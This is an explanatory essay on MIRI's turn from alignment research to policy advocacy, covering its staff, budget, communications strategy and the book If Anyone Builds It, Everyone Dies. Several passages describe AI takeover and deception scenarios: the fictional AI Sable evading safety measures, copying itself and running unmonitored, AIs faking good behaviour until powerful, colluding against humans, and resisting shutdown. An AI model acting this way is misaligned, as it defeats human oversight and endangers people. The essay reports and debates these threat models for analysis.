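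Others at the forum were less worried. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), answers to Schumer's question varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer said afterwards that some participants had been less alarmed than he expected. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* described a split between people convinced of the threat and people who doubted that AGI would arrive soon. The venture capitalist Martin Casado warned the senators in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that doomsday predictions with little or no data behind them could cause panic and misguided regulation.

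The senators talked of five or six possible bills but would not name them. The same afternoon they held a second forum, on national security, and Schumer said afterwards that the United States had to invest more in AI for defence. The day showed that senators would listen politely to MIRI but had strong reasons to want more powerful AI.

### Why the choice depends on how hard alignment is

MIRI chose policy work because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed, though it wrote that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us". It also thought that officials who would not stop large training runs now might still set precedents that a more frightened public could build on later, for instance after a major AI disaster short of extinction.

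Some simple arithmetic shows why this choice made sense to MIRI and not to many other people. The numbers are an illustration and are not MIRI's own. Let *p* be the chance that alignment research succeeds without a halt, *q* the chance of a halt, and *r* the chance of success if there is one. Then

chance of a good outcome = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*p*

The first part covers futures with a halt, and the second covers those without one. Raising *q* by one percentage point moves one point of probability from futures where the chance of success is *p* to futures where it is *r*, so the overall chance of success rises by *r* − *p* of a point. Suppose *r* is 60% and a campaign raises the chance of a halt from 5% to 6%.

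| Chance of success without a halt (*p*) | Good outcome if *q* is 5% | Good outcome if *q* is 6% | Gain from the campaign | Rise in *p* that would gain as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.90% | 5.48% | 0.58 points | 0.61 points |
| 20% | 22.00% | 22.40% | 0.40 points | 0.42 points |
| 50% | 50.50% | 50.60% | 0.10 points | 0.11 points |

The same political success is worth almost six times as much to someone who thinks research has a 2% chance of working as to someone who thinks it has a 50% chance. Two people can therefore agree about how governments behave and still disagree about whether to campaign. A defender of MIRI's update made a similar point in the comments, saying that if powerful AI were easy to direct at concrete tasks, they would rather have used it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. They would not have given up any chance of doing that to make the United States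 and the European Union more likely to agree to monitor large computing clusters.

But governments would not have to be as pessimistic as MIRI. At 20%, the campaign is still worth more than two thirds of its value at 2%. The update's defenders thought officials could fairly easily confirm that nobody had solved alignment, that experts disagreed about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field saw a serious chance of failure. It would be much harder to convince officials that a solution was generations away.

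The choice depends on how far effort can change *p* or *q*, as well as on how low *p* is. If *p* is 2%, researchers would have to raise it to about 2.6% to do as much good as the campaign. Someone with a promising new idea might well find that easier than adding a whole percentage point to the chance of a worldwide halt, but MIRI had no such idea. It had spent years on research that, in its own opinion, had achieved little compared with what was needed, and a few months on publicity that had gone better than expected. That was a reason to try more publicity, but getting a treaty takes far more than a popular article, and MIRI had no evidence about how often one leads to the other.

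The case for a halt also depends on *r* being fairly high. If alignment is so hard that even a long halt would give only a 10% chance of success, an extra point of *q* is worth just 0.08 points when *p* is 2%. MIRI's argument is therefore strongest if alignment is too hard to solve in a decade or two but feasible with much more time. MIRI believes this, and Bourgon told the senators that a large research effort, perhaps lasting generations, would eventually succeed. But the halt would then have to last as long, which is less likely than getting governments to sign one. The formula also leaves out the harm a halt might do, including the risk of war that alarmed critics of the TIME article.

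### Lisa Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities, and MIRI published her objection in a footnote to the update. According to Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, Thiergart had spent several years in machine-learning laboratories and start-ups, and eight months in an alignment training programme. Thiergart agreed that publicity and policy work could help in the short term, but she thought that in the medium to long term MIRI could contribute most, relative to other organisations, through research. She wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental work.

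She wanted MIRI to do research that would help regulators, such as work on safety standards and on measuring the dangers a rule is supposed to limit, rather than return to its old programme. MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to supply some of the theory. She thought the debate badly needed technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, whereas MIRI was planning to offer the public philosophical arguments. Over the next one to three years, she expected influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation.

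Thiergart was largely disputing how to raise *q* in the formula. Some of MIRI's own evidence supports her. MIRI had credited Hinton and Bengio with much of the change in opinion in 2023, and people listened to them because they were distinguished scientists. The senators heard experts contradict one another, a problem that a scientific consensus would solve. Several of Bourgon's proposals also depended on unfinished research, including tests for dangerous abilities and methods of checking what a cluster was doing.

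Her claim about comparative advantage is less convincing. MIRI's best-known work was mathematical, and it had kept most results of its 2017 programme secret, so it had no great reputation among experimental researchers. Its most successful recent work was a magazine article. As Yudkowsky had described in TIME, many researchers at the companies already feared a catastrophe but thought that others would carry on if they stopped. Persuading them would therefore achieve little unless governments stopped everyone at once.

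Thiergart was right to doubt that regulation would come quickly. By December 2026, almost three years later, no government had agreed to a halt. But appeals to the public had reached politicians without a scientific consensus. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that their 2025 book was held up in Congress and praised by people as different as the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Bengio. MIRI also moved partly towards Thiergart's position in 2024 by starting its technical governance team. The team does the kind of research for policymakers that she had asked for, although it has concentrated on how to design and verify a halt, while her main example was safety standards.

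## What did MIRI change in its staff, budget and public communication?

Between 2024 and 2026, MIRI hired writers and policy researchers and parted with its main team of alignment researchers. Its spending rose only moderately, and after two large gifts in early 2026 it had enough money for several years. It decided to state its whole demand bluntly, even if that reduced its influence at first. MIRI could still lose its credibility by being so blunt if AI systems seem to become safer.

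### Staff

At the end of 2022 MIRI had eleven people on its payroll, according to Roko, a forum user who had looked up its tax filing. At the start of 2024 its communications team consisted only of Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work alone since 2014, and Duleba, who had joined full time the previous September. By the end of April the team had hired Stewart and two writers, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe. Late in the year Duleba stepped back to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, took over some of her duties, as Howe recounts in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*.

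In December 2025 the team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI then advertised for two to eight more. Most of the advertised salaries were between $80,000 and $160,000, but MIRI also invited applications from national media figures who would merit a salary of $500,000. By March 2026 the team had grown from five to thirteen, according to a summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125*.

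The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky, the team's original sponsors, no longer expected its work to produce much in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different subject, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. Abram Demski (2024), one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of work for over a month. The discussions before the decision had also taken up much of his research time that year.

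A commenter on MIRI's announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a halt would stop paying for the research a halt was meant to make time for. Someone on MIRI's side replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, but were open to other alignment projects. At the end of 2025 MIRI was still supporting a small amount of alignment research. The reply is a weak answer for anyone who wants a halt so that researchers can solve alignment, though it fits Soares and Yudkowsky's view that people should become smarter before they attempt it. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the split, but came to think that the researchers would do better in an organisation that believed in their work.

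### Money

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Spending was highest in 2020, when the staff was largest, and lowest in 2022, after MIRI had cut back its research. MIRI (2024) expected to spend less in the first full year of the new strategy than in 2020, because hiring takes time.

| Year | Spending | Reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.4 million | about $20 million in total assets |
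| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (projected) | $10 million before the fundraiser |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | roughly tripled by new donations |

For 2026, MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance, and $2.6 million for running the organisation. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

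MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, and it did not know whether donors who had funded mathematics would fund a political campaign. In December 2025 it asked for $6 million, enough to bring its reserves up to two years of spending (MIRI, 2025). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, added $1.6 million in matching funds. The $3.4 million total was 57% of the target but more than any previous MIRI fundraiser had raised. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money.

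MIRI then received two much larger gifts, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors together. MIRI can therefore afford its plans, but it depends heavily on a few rich people.

### The communications strategy

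Duleba wrote the strategy that MIRI published in May 2024. She feared that the compromises politicians usually make to pass laws would render any law meant to prevent extinction useless. MIRI believed that politicians would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. So MIRI planned to tell them this directly and ask for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development.

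Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic by staying within the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians consider respectable, and not wasting credibility on sounding strange. MIRI rejected the advice mainly because it thought a mild message could not justify a measure as drastic as a halt. A senator who hears only that AI needs better testing has no reason to close the world's largest computing centres. MIRI also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Another reason was that many other organisations were already following the advice, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private.

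MIRI most wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach the voters policymakers have to please and the advisers they rely on, especially those with national security experience. It did not expect to persuade most recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. Most of its material would be for beginners, but MIRI still wanted to argue with technical readers, because only they could hold it to a high standard.

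The strategy divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave". Rock is material that should stay useful for years, such as a book or a website, and wave is material that follows the news, such as interviews and social media posts. Someone might hear a MIRI speaker on a talk show, read the website, and then subscribe to the newsletter. MIRI decided to start with the rock, because there was little point in attracting people if it had nothing good to show them.

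MIRI chose not to organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because others were better at both. It also wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already overstretched.

By 2026 MIRI was producing much more topical content. Its news channel, AI StopWatch, publishes every day and covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will take more interest in its long-term warnings. This approach is gentler than the one Duleba described, though MIRI has not softened its demand for a halt. MIRI has also moved a little closer to the protest movement, and in June 2026 it used its newsletter to tell readers how to register for a march in San Francisco.

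### What the law allows

MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it can do only a limited amount of lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation. By default, the Internal Revenue Service decides whether a charity lobbies too much by looking at all the circumstances, including the money it spends on lobbying and the time its staff and volunteers spend on it. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption.

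A charity can choose a clearer test based only on spending. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, one that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its charitable purposes may spend this much on lobbying:

$225,000 + 5% of its spending above $1.5 million

If MIRI chose this test and its whole $8 million budget for 2026 counted, it could spend $550,000 on lobbying, or about 7% of the budget. The limit never exceeds $1 million, however large the charity. A charity that exceeds its limit in a year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that keeps lobbying too much over four years may lose its tax exemption.

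These rules let MIRI publish books and explain the danger of AI to the public, which is most of what it does, but make it harder to employ a large staff to lobby Congress for particular bills. MIRI therefore works with organisations whose legal structures leave them freer to lobby.

### *The Problem*, *The Briefing* and a quiet year

Apart from the book, MIRI's main texts for newcomers are *The Problem* and a much shorter summary, *The Briefing*. MIRI put both on its new website in February 2025. *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will probably pursue goals, that these will probably be the wrong ones, and that the result would be lethal. It also argues that governments can still prevent this.

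*The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish to show that a machine can pursue a goal without having feelings. Stockfish takes pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates its opponent, and if an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another way to win. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with almost any goal would likewise treat people who tried to change it or switch it off as obstacles. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

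The wording of *The Briefing* has become blunter. The printed version of September 2024 called superintelligence "an imminent risk of human extinction" (MIRI, 2024), and the website now calls extinction the "default consequence" of superintelligence. In both versions, MIRI asks for a worldwide ban, and for an off switch that might attract wider support in the near term. *The Problem* argues that an off switch would also be useful in smaller emergencies, for example if bots were spreading false information during an epidemic. MIRI is therefore willing to propose measures short of a halt, as long as it does not have to present them as sufficient.

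MIRI's work with officials began with written comments. In 2024 its technical governance team answered US government requests for views on openly released AI models and on how agencies buy AI, and commented on four senators' framework for AI risks. In 2024 and 2025 the team joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, where it tried to get the code to cover misalignment. In late November 2025 a Canadian House of Commons committee invited Bourgon to testify. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers have held most of the meetings with officials, and MIRI wants more people who can do this. In 2026 MIRI also published short policy memos, including one that collects statements by Chinese officials to show that China is willing to discuss AI governance.

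Little of this was visible in 2024. A reader of MIRI's year-end funding post complained that it contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done, and asked why donors should prefer MIRI to other groups. MIRI replied that it had spent much of the year "revving up" by hiring new teams, moving to a larger office and working on projects it would announce later. It added that donors could reasonably wait until it made a proper request for money.

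Howe admitted that some of the team were disappointed too. They had missed their 2024 launch dates for the website, partly because of trouble with web developers but mostly because they could not agree on how to write for the public. The senior staff knew how clever technical people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group doubted the other's methods. For 2025 the team planned to publish on time, even if the result was a little awkward. The website and then the book came out that year, so the reply to the complaint was fair. But a year of preparation was a long delay for people who thought AGI might be only a few years away.

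### Does it help to refuse to compromise?

MIRI argues for candour because people cannot discuss a proposal that nobody makes. Even if most voters dislike a halt, hearing someone ask for one may make it easier for a politician to mention it. The reception of the TIME article had encouraged this view. In 2026 Soares took part in a public debate on AI hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. A prominent person can thus endorse the full demand in public, but one example is little evidence of how often bluntness persuades people or puts them off. MIRI accepted in its strategy that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term".

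Wei Dai, a computer scientist and the commenter who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, worried about MIRI's long-term credibility. In the discussion of MIRI's January 2024 update, he imagined that MIRI used all its publicity to argue that alignment is hard, and that researchers then seemed to make progress. Whether the progress was real or fake in a way that most people could not detect, MIRI and its allies might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other reasons for concern. Dai added that such a mistake could discredit everyone who called for a pause.

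MIRI's side replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if alignment turned out to be easy, people should trust MIRI less and trust whoever had been right more. MIRI had other arguments, such as the lack of any agreed solution, but it would not play down the difficulty of alignment, which it considered real and important to its case. It was especially wary of talking about people misusing a superintelligence, because that might convince governments that someone could control one and so encourage them to race to build it first.

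This is a good answer if the progress is real. If MIRI is right and the progress is fake, MIRI would lose its credibility when its warning mattered most. On MIRI's own theory this is quite likely, because a system with bad goals may behave well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Several years of well-behaved AI would therefore reassure almost everyone except MIRI. By late 2026 this had not happened, and MIRI was writing about a series of incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue.

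Officials who cannot tell real progress from fake will ask technical experts, so MIRI needs some of those experts on its side. A critic on LessWrong complained in 2024 that MIRI neglected its best-informed opponents. The critic thought unpaid writers such as the alignment researcher Alex Turner were out-arguing MIRI's full-time staff, and could imagine Turner testifying to Congress against a shutdown. A more sympathetic commenter disagreed that MIRI was losing the argument and thought its time was better spent on curious policymakers, who ask different questions. The critic replied that those policymakers would also talk to other technical groups, so MIRI's arguments would have to withstand those groups' objections.

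## What does the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argue?

In their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or why. They therefore ask governments to stop all work that could lead to one. Their argument is strongest on how little engineers understand the systems they make, and weaker on whether engineers could correct those systems in time and whether humanity would lose a fight with a superintelligence. Kraus, who reviewed the book for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called its central thesis unproven but thought that even a small chance of extinction was arguably too high.

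### The argument in outline

The case has four premises:

1. Companies grow AI systems by training and do not design them, so nobody knows in detail how the systems work.
2. Training gives the systems drives that nobody chose.
3. A system far smarter than humans would act on those drives, at humanity's expense.
4. Humanity would lose the resulting conflict.

*Conclusion:* if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die.

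The conclusion follows only if engineers also fail to find and correct the bad drives before the system is too powerful to stop. A separate chapter, "A Cursed Problem", argues that they would fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not forecast when superintelligence will arrive, but they think someone will build it eventually unless governments prevent it. Some companies openly plan to build it and expect to make a lot of money from it. AI systems that do AI research could speed up the work, and no law of physics keeps machines from outthinking humans.

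Kraus did not dispute the first premise, but he thought the book left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

### How companies grow an AI

The first premise follows from how models are trained. Engineers don't write a model's behaviour, and they don't know how to read it from the model's billions of numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

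The premise would be false if researchers could inspect a new model's numbers and correctly predict what it would do in untested situations. Researchers have made progress in interpreting models, but Kraus still described modern chatbots as fundamentally opaque.

### The ice cream example

The main argument for the second premise is an analogy with evolution. Yudkowsky used contraception as his example in *AGI Ruin*, and the book adds ice cream. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children. Food was scarce for most of human history, so people who liked sweet and fatty things tended to eat enough, and the taste for them spread. Liking sugar is different from wanting to survive, but for a very long time it led to much the same behaviour. Then people became clever enough to make ice cream and Doritos, and many now eat more of them than is good for them. People also invented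 sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI trained to be helpful and honest might find its own equivalent of ice cream, something that satisfies its drives better than helping people does. They doubt that engineers could predict what it would be, just as nobody could have predicted sucralose from knowing only that natural selection favours survival and reproduction.

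The analogy alone supports only a modest claim, that the link between what engineers train for and what they get is complicated and poorly understood. If all the complications appeared early and were easy to fix, the book says, its claim would be only that "if *any fool* builds it, everyone dies". Its stronger claim depends on some complications appearing late, for instance after an AI has reflected on its own goals or built new AIs, when the book says they will be extremely hard to detect or correct.

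Training differs from natural selection in ways that may help. Kraus points out that no engineer oversaw evolution. An engineer can pause an AI's training, check its progress, devise difficult tests and change the process. Companies also have to make useful products and obey laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise a different contrast, which they think makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they note that natural selection strongly favours simple solutions because it has to produce a whole brain from a small genome. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and the simplest way to produce an animal that looks like a good friend is to produce one that is. Gradient descent adjusts every number in a model directly, so simplicity matters less, and it could more easily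 produce an AI that only looks friendly. But this direct control may also let engineers correct a model's drives much more precisely than breeding or evolution could, so it is unclear whether the difference strengthens or weakens their argument.

The second premise would look much weaker if models kept the goals their makers intended as they became more capable, even in situations unlike their training and when they had good evidence that nobody was watching. The flattery of today's chatbots supports the premise but is not strong evidence for the conclusion, because the book's argument depends on flaws that stay hidden, while flattery is visible to everyone and companies can work on it.

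### From drives to conflict

The book uses a chess program, as MIRI's *The Problem* does, to show that a machine can "want" something without feeling anything. It also argues that training AI to succeed rewards persistence, because hard tasks require it. Businesses are deliberately building agents that pursue goals with little supervision, since such systems could be useful and profitable.

A superintelligence with strange goals would look for the most efficient way to achieve them, and that is unlikely to involve keeping billions of humans alive. Humans would use land and energy that it could put to other purposes, and they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it.

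One way to test this premise is to watch how AI systems respond to obstacles in long, difficult projects. If very capable systems reliably stopped and asked for instructions, the book's claim that competence brings persistence would be wrong. More likely, systems will persist, but only at the task someone has given them. A chess program keeps searching for winning moves but plans nothing outside the game. To threaten humanity, an AI would need much broader and longer-lasting drives, and its persistence at single tasks does not show that it has them.

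### Who would win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They expect the superintelligence to use science that humans have not discovered, to think perhaps thousands of times faster than people, and to copy itself in minutes. MIRI's *The Problem*, written independently of the book, adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, but use far more energy for the same work. This suggests that brains are nowhere near the physical limit, although switching speed is not the same as speed of thought.

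Three chapters tell the story of a fictional AI called Sable. It gets round its safety measures, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It then starts a pandemic, improves itself until it is a true superintelligence, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

The story is meant to help readers who cannot picture how a computer program could harm anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer it as a forecast, and at many points Sable tries several tactics and the plot does not depend on which one works. They are confident about the ending, just as someone can be confident that a chess program will beat a beginner without knowing its moves. But people are confident about chess because they have seen programs beat beginners many times, and nobody has seen a superintelligence fight anyone.

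Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that Sable's successes show where people could obstruct a real system. Researchers could be more cautious when a model starts thinking in a language they cannot read. Companies could guard their models better, biology laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable model writes. It is also unclear how quickly even a superintelligence could develop new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would run simulations, learn as much as possible from existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that a moderately superhuman AI would find it easy.

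He also expects that billions of other capable AI agents could exist by then, and that some might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents loyal to humans, so they might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. This reply depends on the second premise, because if alignment is even moderately successful, enough of the agents might be loyal to humans to stop the others.

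The fourth premise would be less plausible if very capable AIs repeatedly failed to get past defences that people had built with the help of weaker AIs, or if laboratory science stayed slow after AI had become far better than any human at theory. Such results would be stronger evidence about systems slightly ahead of humans than about one as far ahead as the book describes.

### Would anyone notice in time?

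At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when the book came out. Even so, its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and governments have no meaningful rules for AI. When intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. Kraus found this unrealistic for 2025 and seriously implausible for a world with AI as capable as Sable. He expected job losses, scams and other visible trouble to alarm people well before AI became that capable.

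He was partly right. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, fourteen months after the book's publication, so real systems had matched Sable in this one respect. People were also much more aware of the danger than in the story, and the press reported that AI agents were behind the Hugging Face hack in July. But this awareness had not led any government to agree to a halt.

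*Will there be warning shots?* predicts that AIs will try to escape a little harder each time, that each attempt will seem like an old story, and that by the time one succeeds it will be too late. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* adds that warnings only help people who know what to do about them. It gives the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to see the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible, which imploded in 2023. These views would prove too pessimistic if governments stopped a dangerous project because of a warning that fell well short of a catastrophe, and kept it stopped until someone had found and fixed the cause.

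### Why trial and error might not be enough

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps Yudkowsky's claim from *AGI Ruin* that alignment has to work on the first critical try. *A Closer Look at Before and After* supports this claim by dividing AI development into a period called Before, when AIs are too weak to kill everyone and see no realistic chance of doing so, and a period called After, when an AI could kill everyone and knows that it could. Researchers can test their alignment methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second.

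*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares testing an AI to trying out a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob may behave perfectly, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so the trial doesn't show whether he would order the army to intimidate parliament. Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a real chance to take over, but then they would be testing an AI stupid enough to fall for the trick.

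The book compares alignment to three kinds of engineering in which mistakes are hard to correct. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch. Reactions in a nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than the operators can respond. In computer security, the defences have to hold against an opponent looking for a case the designers missed, and in alignment that opponent might be the AI itself. Provisions for fixing mistakes can also fail. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive new software on Mars, but in 1982 a battery update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

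Yudkowsky and Soares set a fairly low standard for success. *Resources for Chapter 10* defines alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe, which does not require it to share every human value. They still think meeting this standard is far beyond humanity's present knowledge and skill.

Kraus thinks such comparisons can mislead, because AI has no clear precedent. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it can improve and copy itself. One could answer that nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, while today's AI consists largely of fairly harmless chat assistants. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* complains that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the ones that worked.

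A more serious objection is that the line between Before and After may not be sharp. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to climbing a ladder. Every rung brings a bigger reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Kraus suggests that they may expect machine intelligence to jump suddenly, as human intelligence pulled far ahead of chimpanzees' once our brains grew several times larger. Without such a jump, researchers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, much as Christiano had hoped.

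Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help researchers find flaws in models, though not necessarily fix them, and they believe that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a middle stage, in which systems are capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough not to kill anyone. If such a system produced a method that people could check, and the method worked on several generations of more capable systems, this would be good evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

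Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not accept success with weaker systems as sufficient evidence. In the same supplement, they point out that Newton's theory of motion made accurate predictions in a thousand areas but would still fail anyone who tried to send a spacecraft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. This is a good example of a successful theory breaking down in new conditions. But if no amount of success with weaker systems can be strong evidence, the claim that trial and error will fail becomes almost impossible to test. A fairer test would be whether researchers can predict how the next generation's goals will differ from the last one's. If they were right several times in a row, Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence would be hard to justify, even though nobody would have tested the researchers'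 theory on an AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

### "Shut It Down"

The book argues for stopping AI development well short of any plausible danger, because nobody knows how much computing power or what new method would be enough for superintelligence. Its chapter "Shut It Down" proposes an international treaty to ban all research and development that could lead to superintelligence and to monitor most high-performance AI chips. The book suggests that nobody should be allowed to keep more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring.

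That is an extremely low limit. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* puts the price of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at about $30,000, so eight would cost roughly $240,000. It estimates that training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. The limit would leave ordinary home computers alone but would affect many university laboratories and small companies, which could still own more chips if they accepted inspections. MIRI later doubled the limit, and the *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement sets it at the computing power of 16 H100s.

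The book also proposes making it illegal to publish certain AI research or carry out certain experiments, to slow the improvement of methods. It estimates that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people have the skills to make important advances in method, and predicts that most of them would obey the law. As a precedent, it cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led biologists to give up some genetic experiments voluntarily. Under this proposal, existing systems such as ChatGPT could keep running on monitored chips. But the book also says that preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", which is much broader than a ban on the most capable systems.

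For enforcement, Yudkowsky and Soares rely first on fear, because they think governments are unlikely to run secret projects if their leaders understand that a superintelligence would kill them and their families. This would work only on leaders who accept the book's premises, and a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would have a strong reason to cheat. The draft treaty in the online supplement therefore also covers countries that refuse to join. Under Article I, members must assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent such countries from developing superintelligence. The article does not define "reasonable", so it is unclear how far members could go, including whether they could use the airstrikes that Yudkowsky had called for in TIME.

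*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is offered as an illustration and acknowledges that it was not written by policymakers or experts in international law. It is much more definite that governments should start tracking chips now, even if they are not yet convinced of the danger. Governments could control the supply fairly easily today because only a few companies, including TSMC in Taiwan, can make advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine that the most advanced ones require. As more chips spread around the world and better methods reduce the number needed, a halt would require more intrusive measures and be more likely to fail.

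## How was the book promoted, and how did the wider public receive it?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* immediately became a bestseller and won public support from both left and right. Reviewers disagreed sharply about it, and their most common complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares had not proved their case. The number of people the book persuaded is much harder to estimate, because MIRI had to rely mostly on impressions and because a series of incidents with AI systems in 2026 alarmed people who had never read it.

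### The launch

MIRI had self-published most of its earlier writing online. For the book, it wanted readers who had never heard of LessWrong, so it worked with commercial publishers, Little, Brown in the United States and Bodley Head in Britain. *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (Soares, 2025) announced it in May and asked people to preorder it, four months before its release. One reader asked why MIRI didn't release the text immediately if the threat was so urgent. A MIRI employee replied that September was about as soon as a publisher could release it, and that MIRI expected self-publishing to reach a much smaller audience.

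Advance orders count towards first-week sales, which decide a book's place on the bestseller lists. They also affect how many copies the publisher prints, and therefore how many the shops stock and how prominently they display them. The publishers told Soares that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of making the lists, and that 20,000 would be a big deal. Buying in bulk would not help, because the people who compile the lists discount bulk orders.

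MIRI offered people who preordered the book two online events, one of them a conversation between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why. MIRI's *IABIED* (2025) announced an advertisement design competition, with $1,000 for each design MIRI used on a San Francisco billboard or in the Washington or New York subways. On the day the book came out, alexvermeer's *‘If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies’ release day!* offered discussion questions and help for reading groups.

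MIRI had tested drafts mainly on people who knew nothing about the subject. When a commenter asked whether informed sceptics had also read them, Soares replied that MIRI would address their objections in the online supplement. The commenter still worried that writing eloquent allegories for a mass audience would lead MIRI to neglect the arguments that might convince experts.

According to MIRI (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS. They also appeared on shows with very different audiences, including ones hosted by the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, the science YouTuber Hank Green and the writer Sam Harris. MIRI reported that these appearances had millions of views by December.

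The book ranked seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction on the New York Times lists dated 5 October 2025, and eighth in hardcover nonfiction according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post. A commenter there was puzzled that a bestseller had so few Amazon reviews, and asked what a place on the list meant. It means that a book outsold most of its competitors that week, which could take many copies or fairly few. MIRI's December account of the launch gave the book's rank but not its sales figures. Advance orders also concentrated purchases by MIRI's existing supporters in the first week, so the rank probably exaggerates the book's appeal to other readers.

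### Endorsements

MIRI's staff sent most of the advance copies to people whose support would be useful, often without knowing what they thought about AI. The staff expected several recipients to disagree with the book, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, but both endorsed it. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bourgon, 2025) describes the response from national security professionals as especially surprising. Bernanke's endorsement came about partly through a LessWrong user who played board games online every week with a childhood friend, the son of a prominent economist. The user gave the friend a copy, and the friend liked it enough to recommend it to Bernanke.

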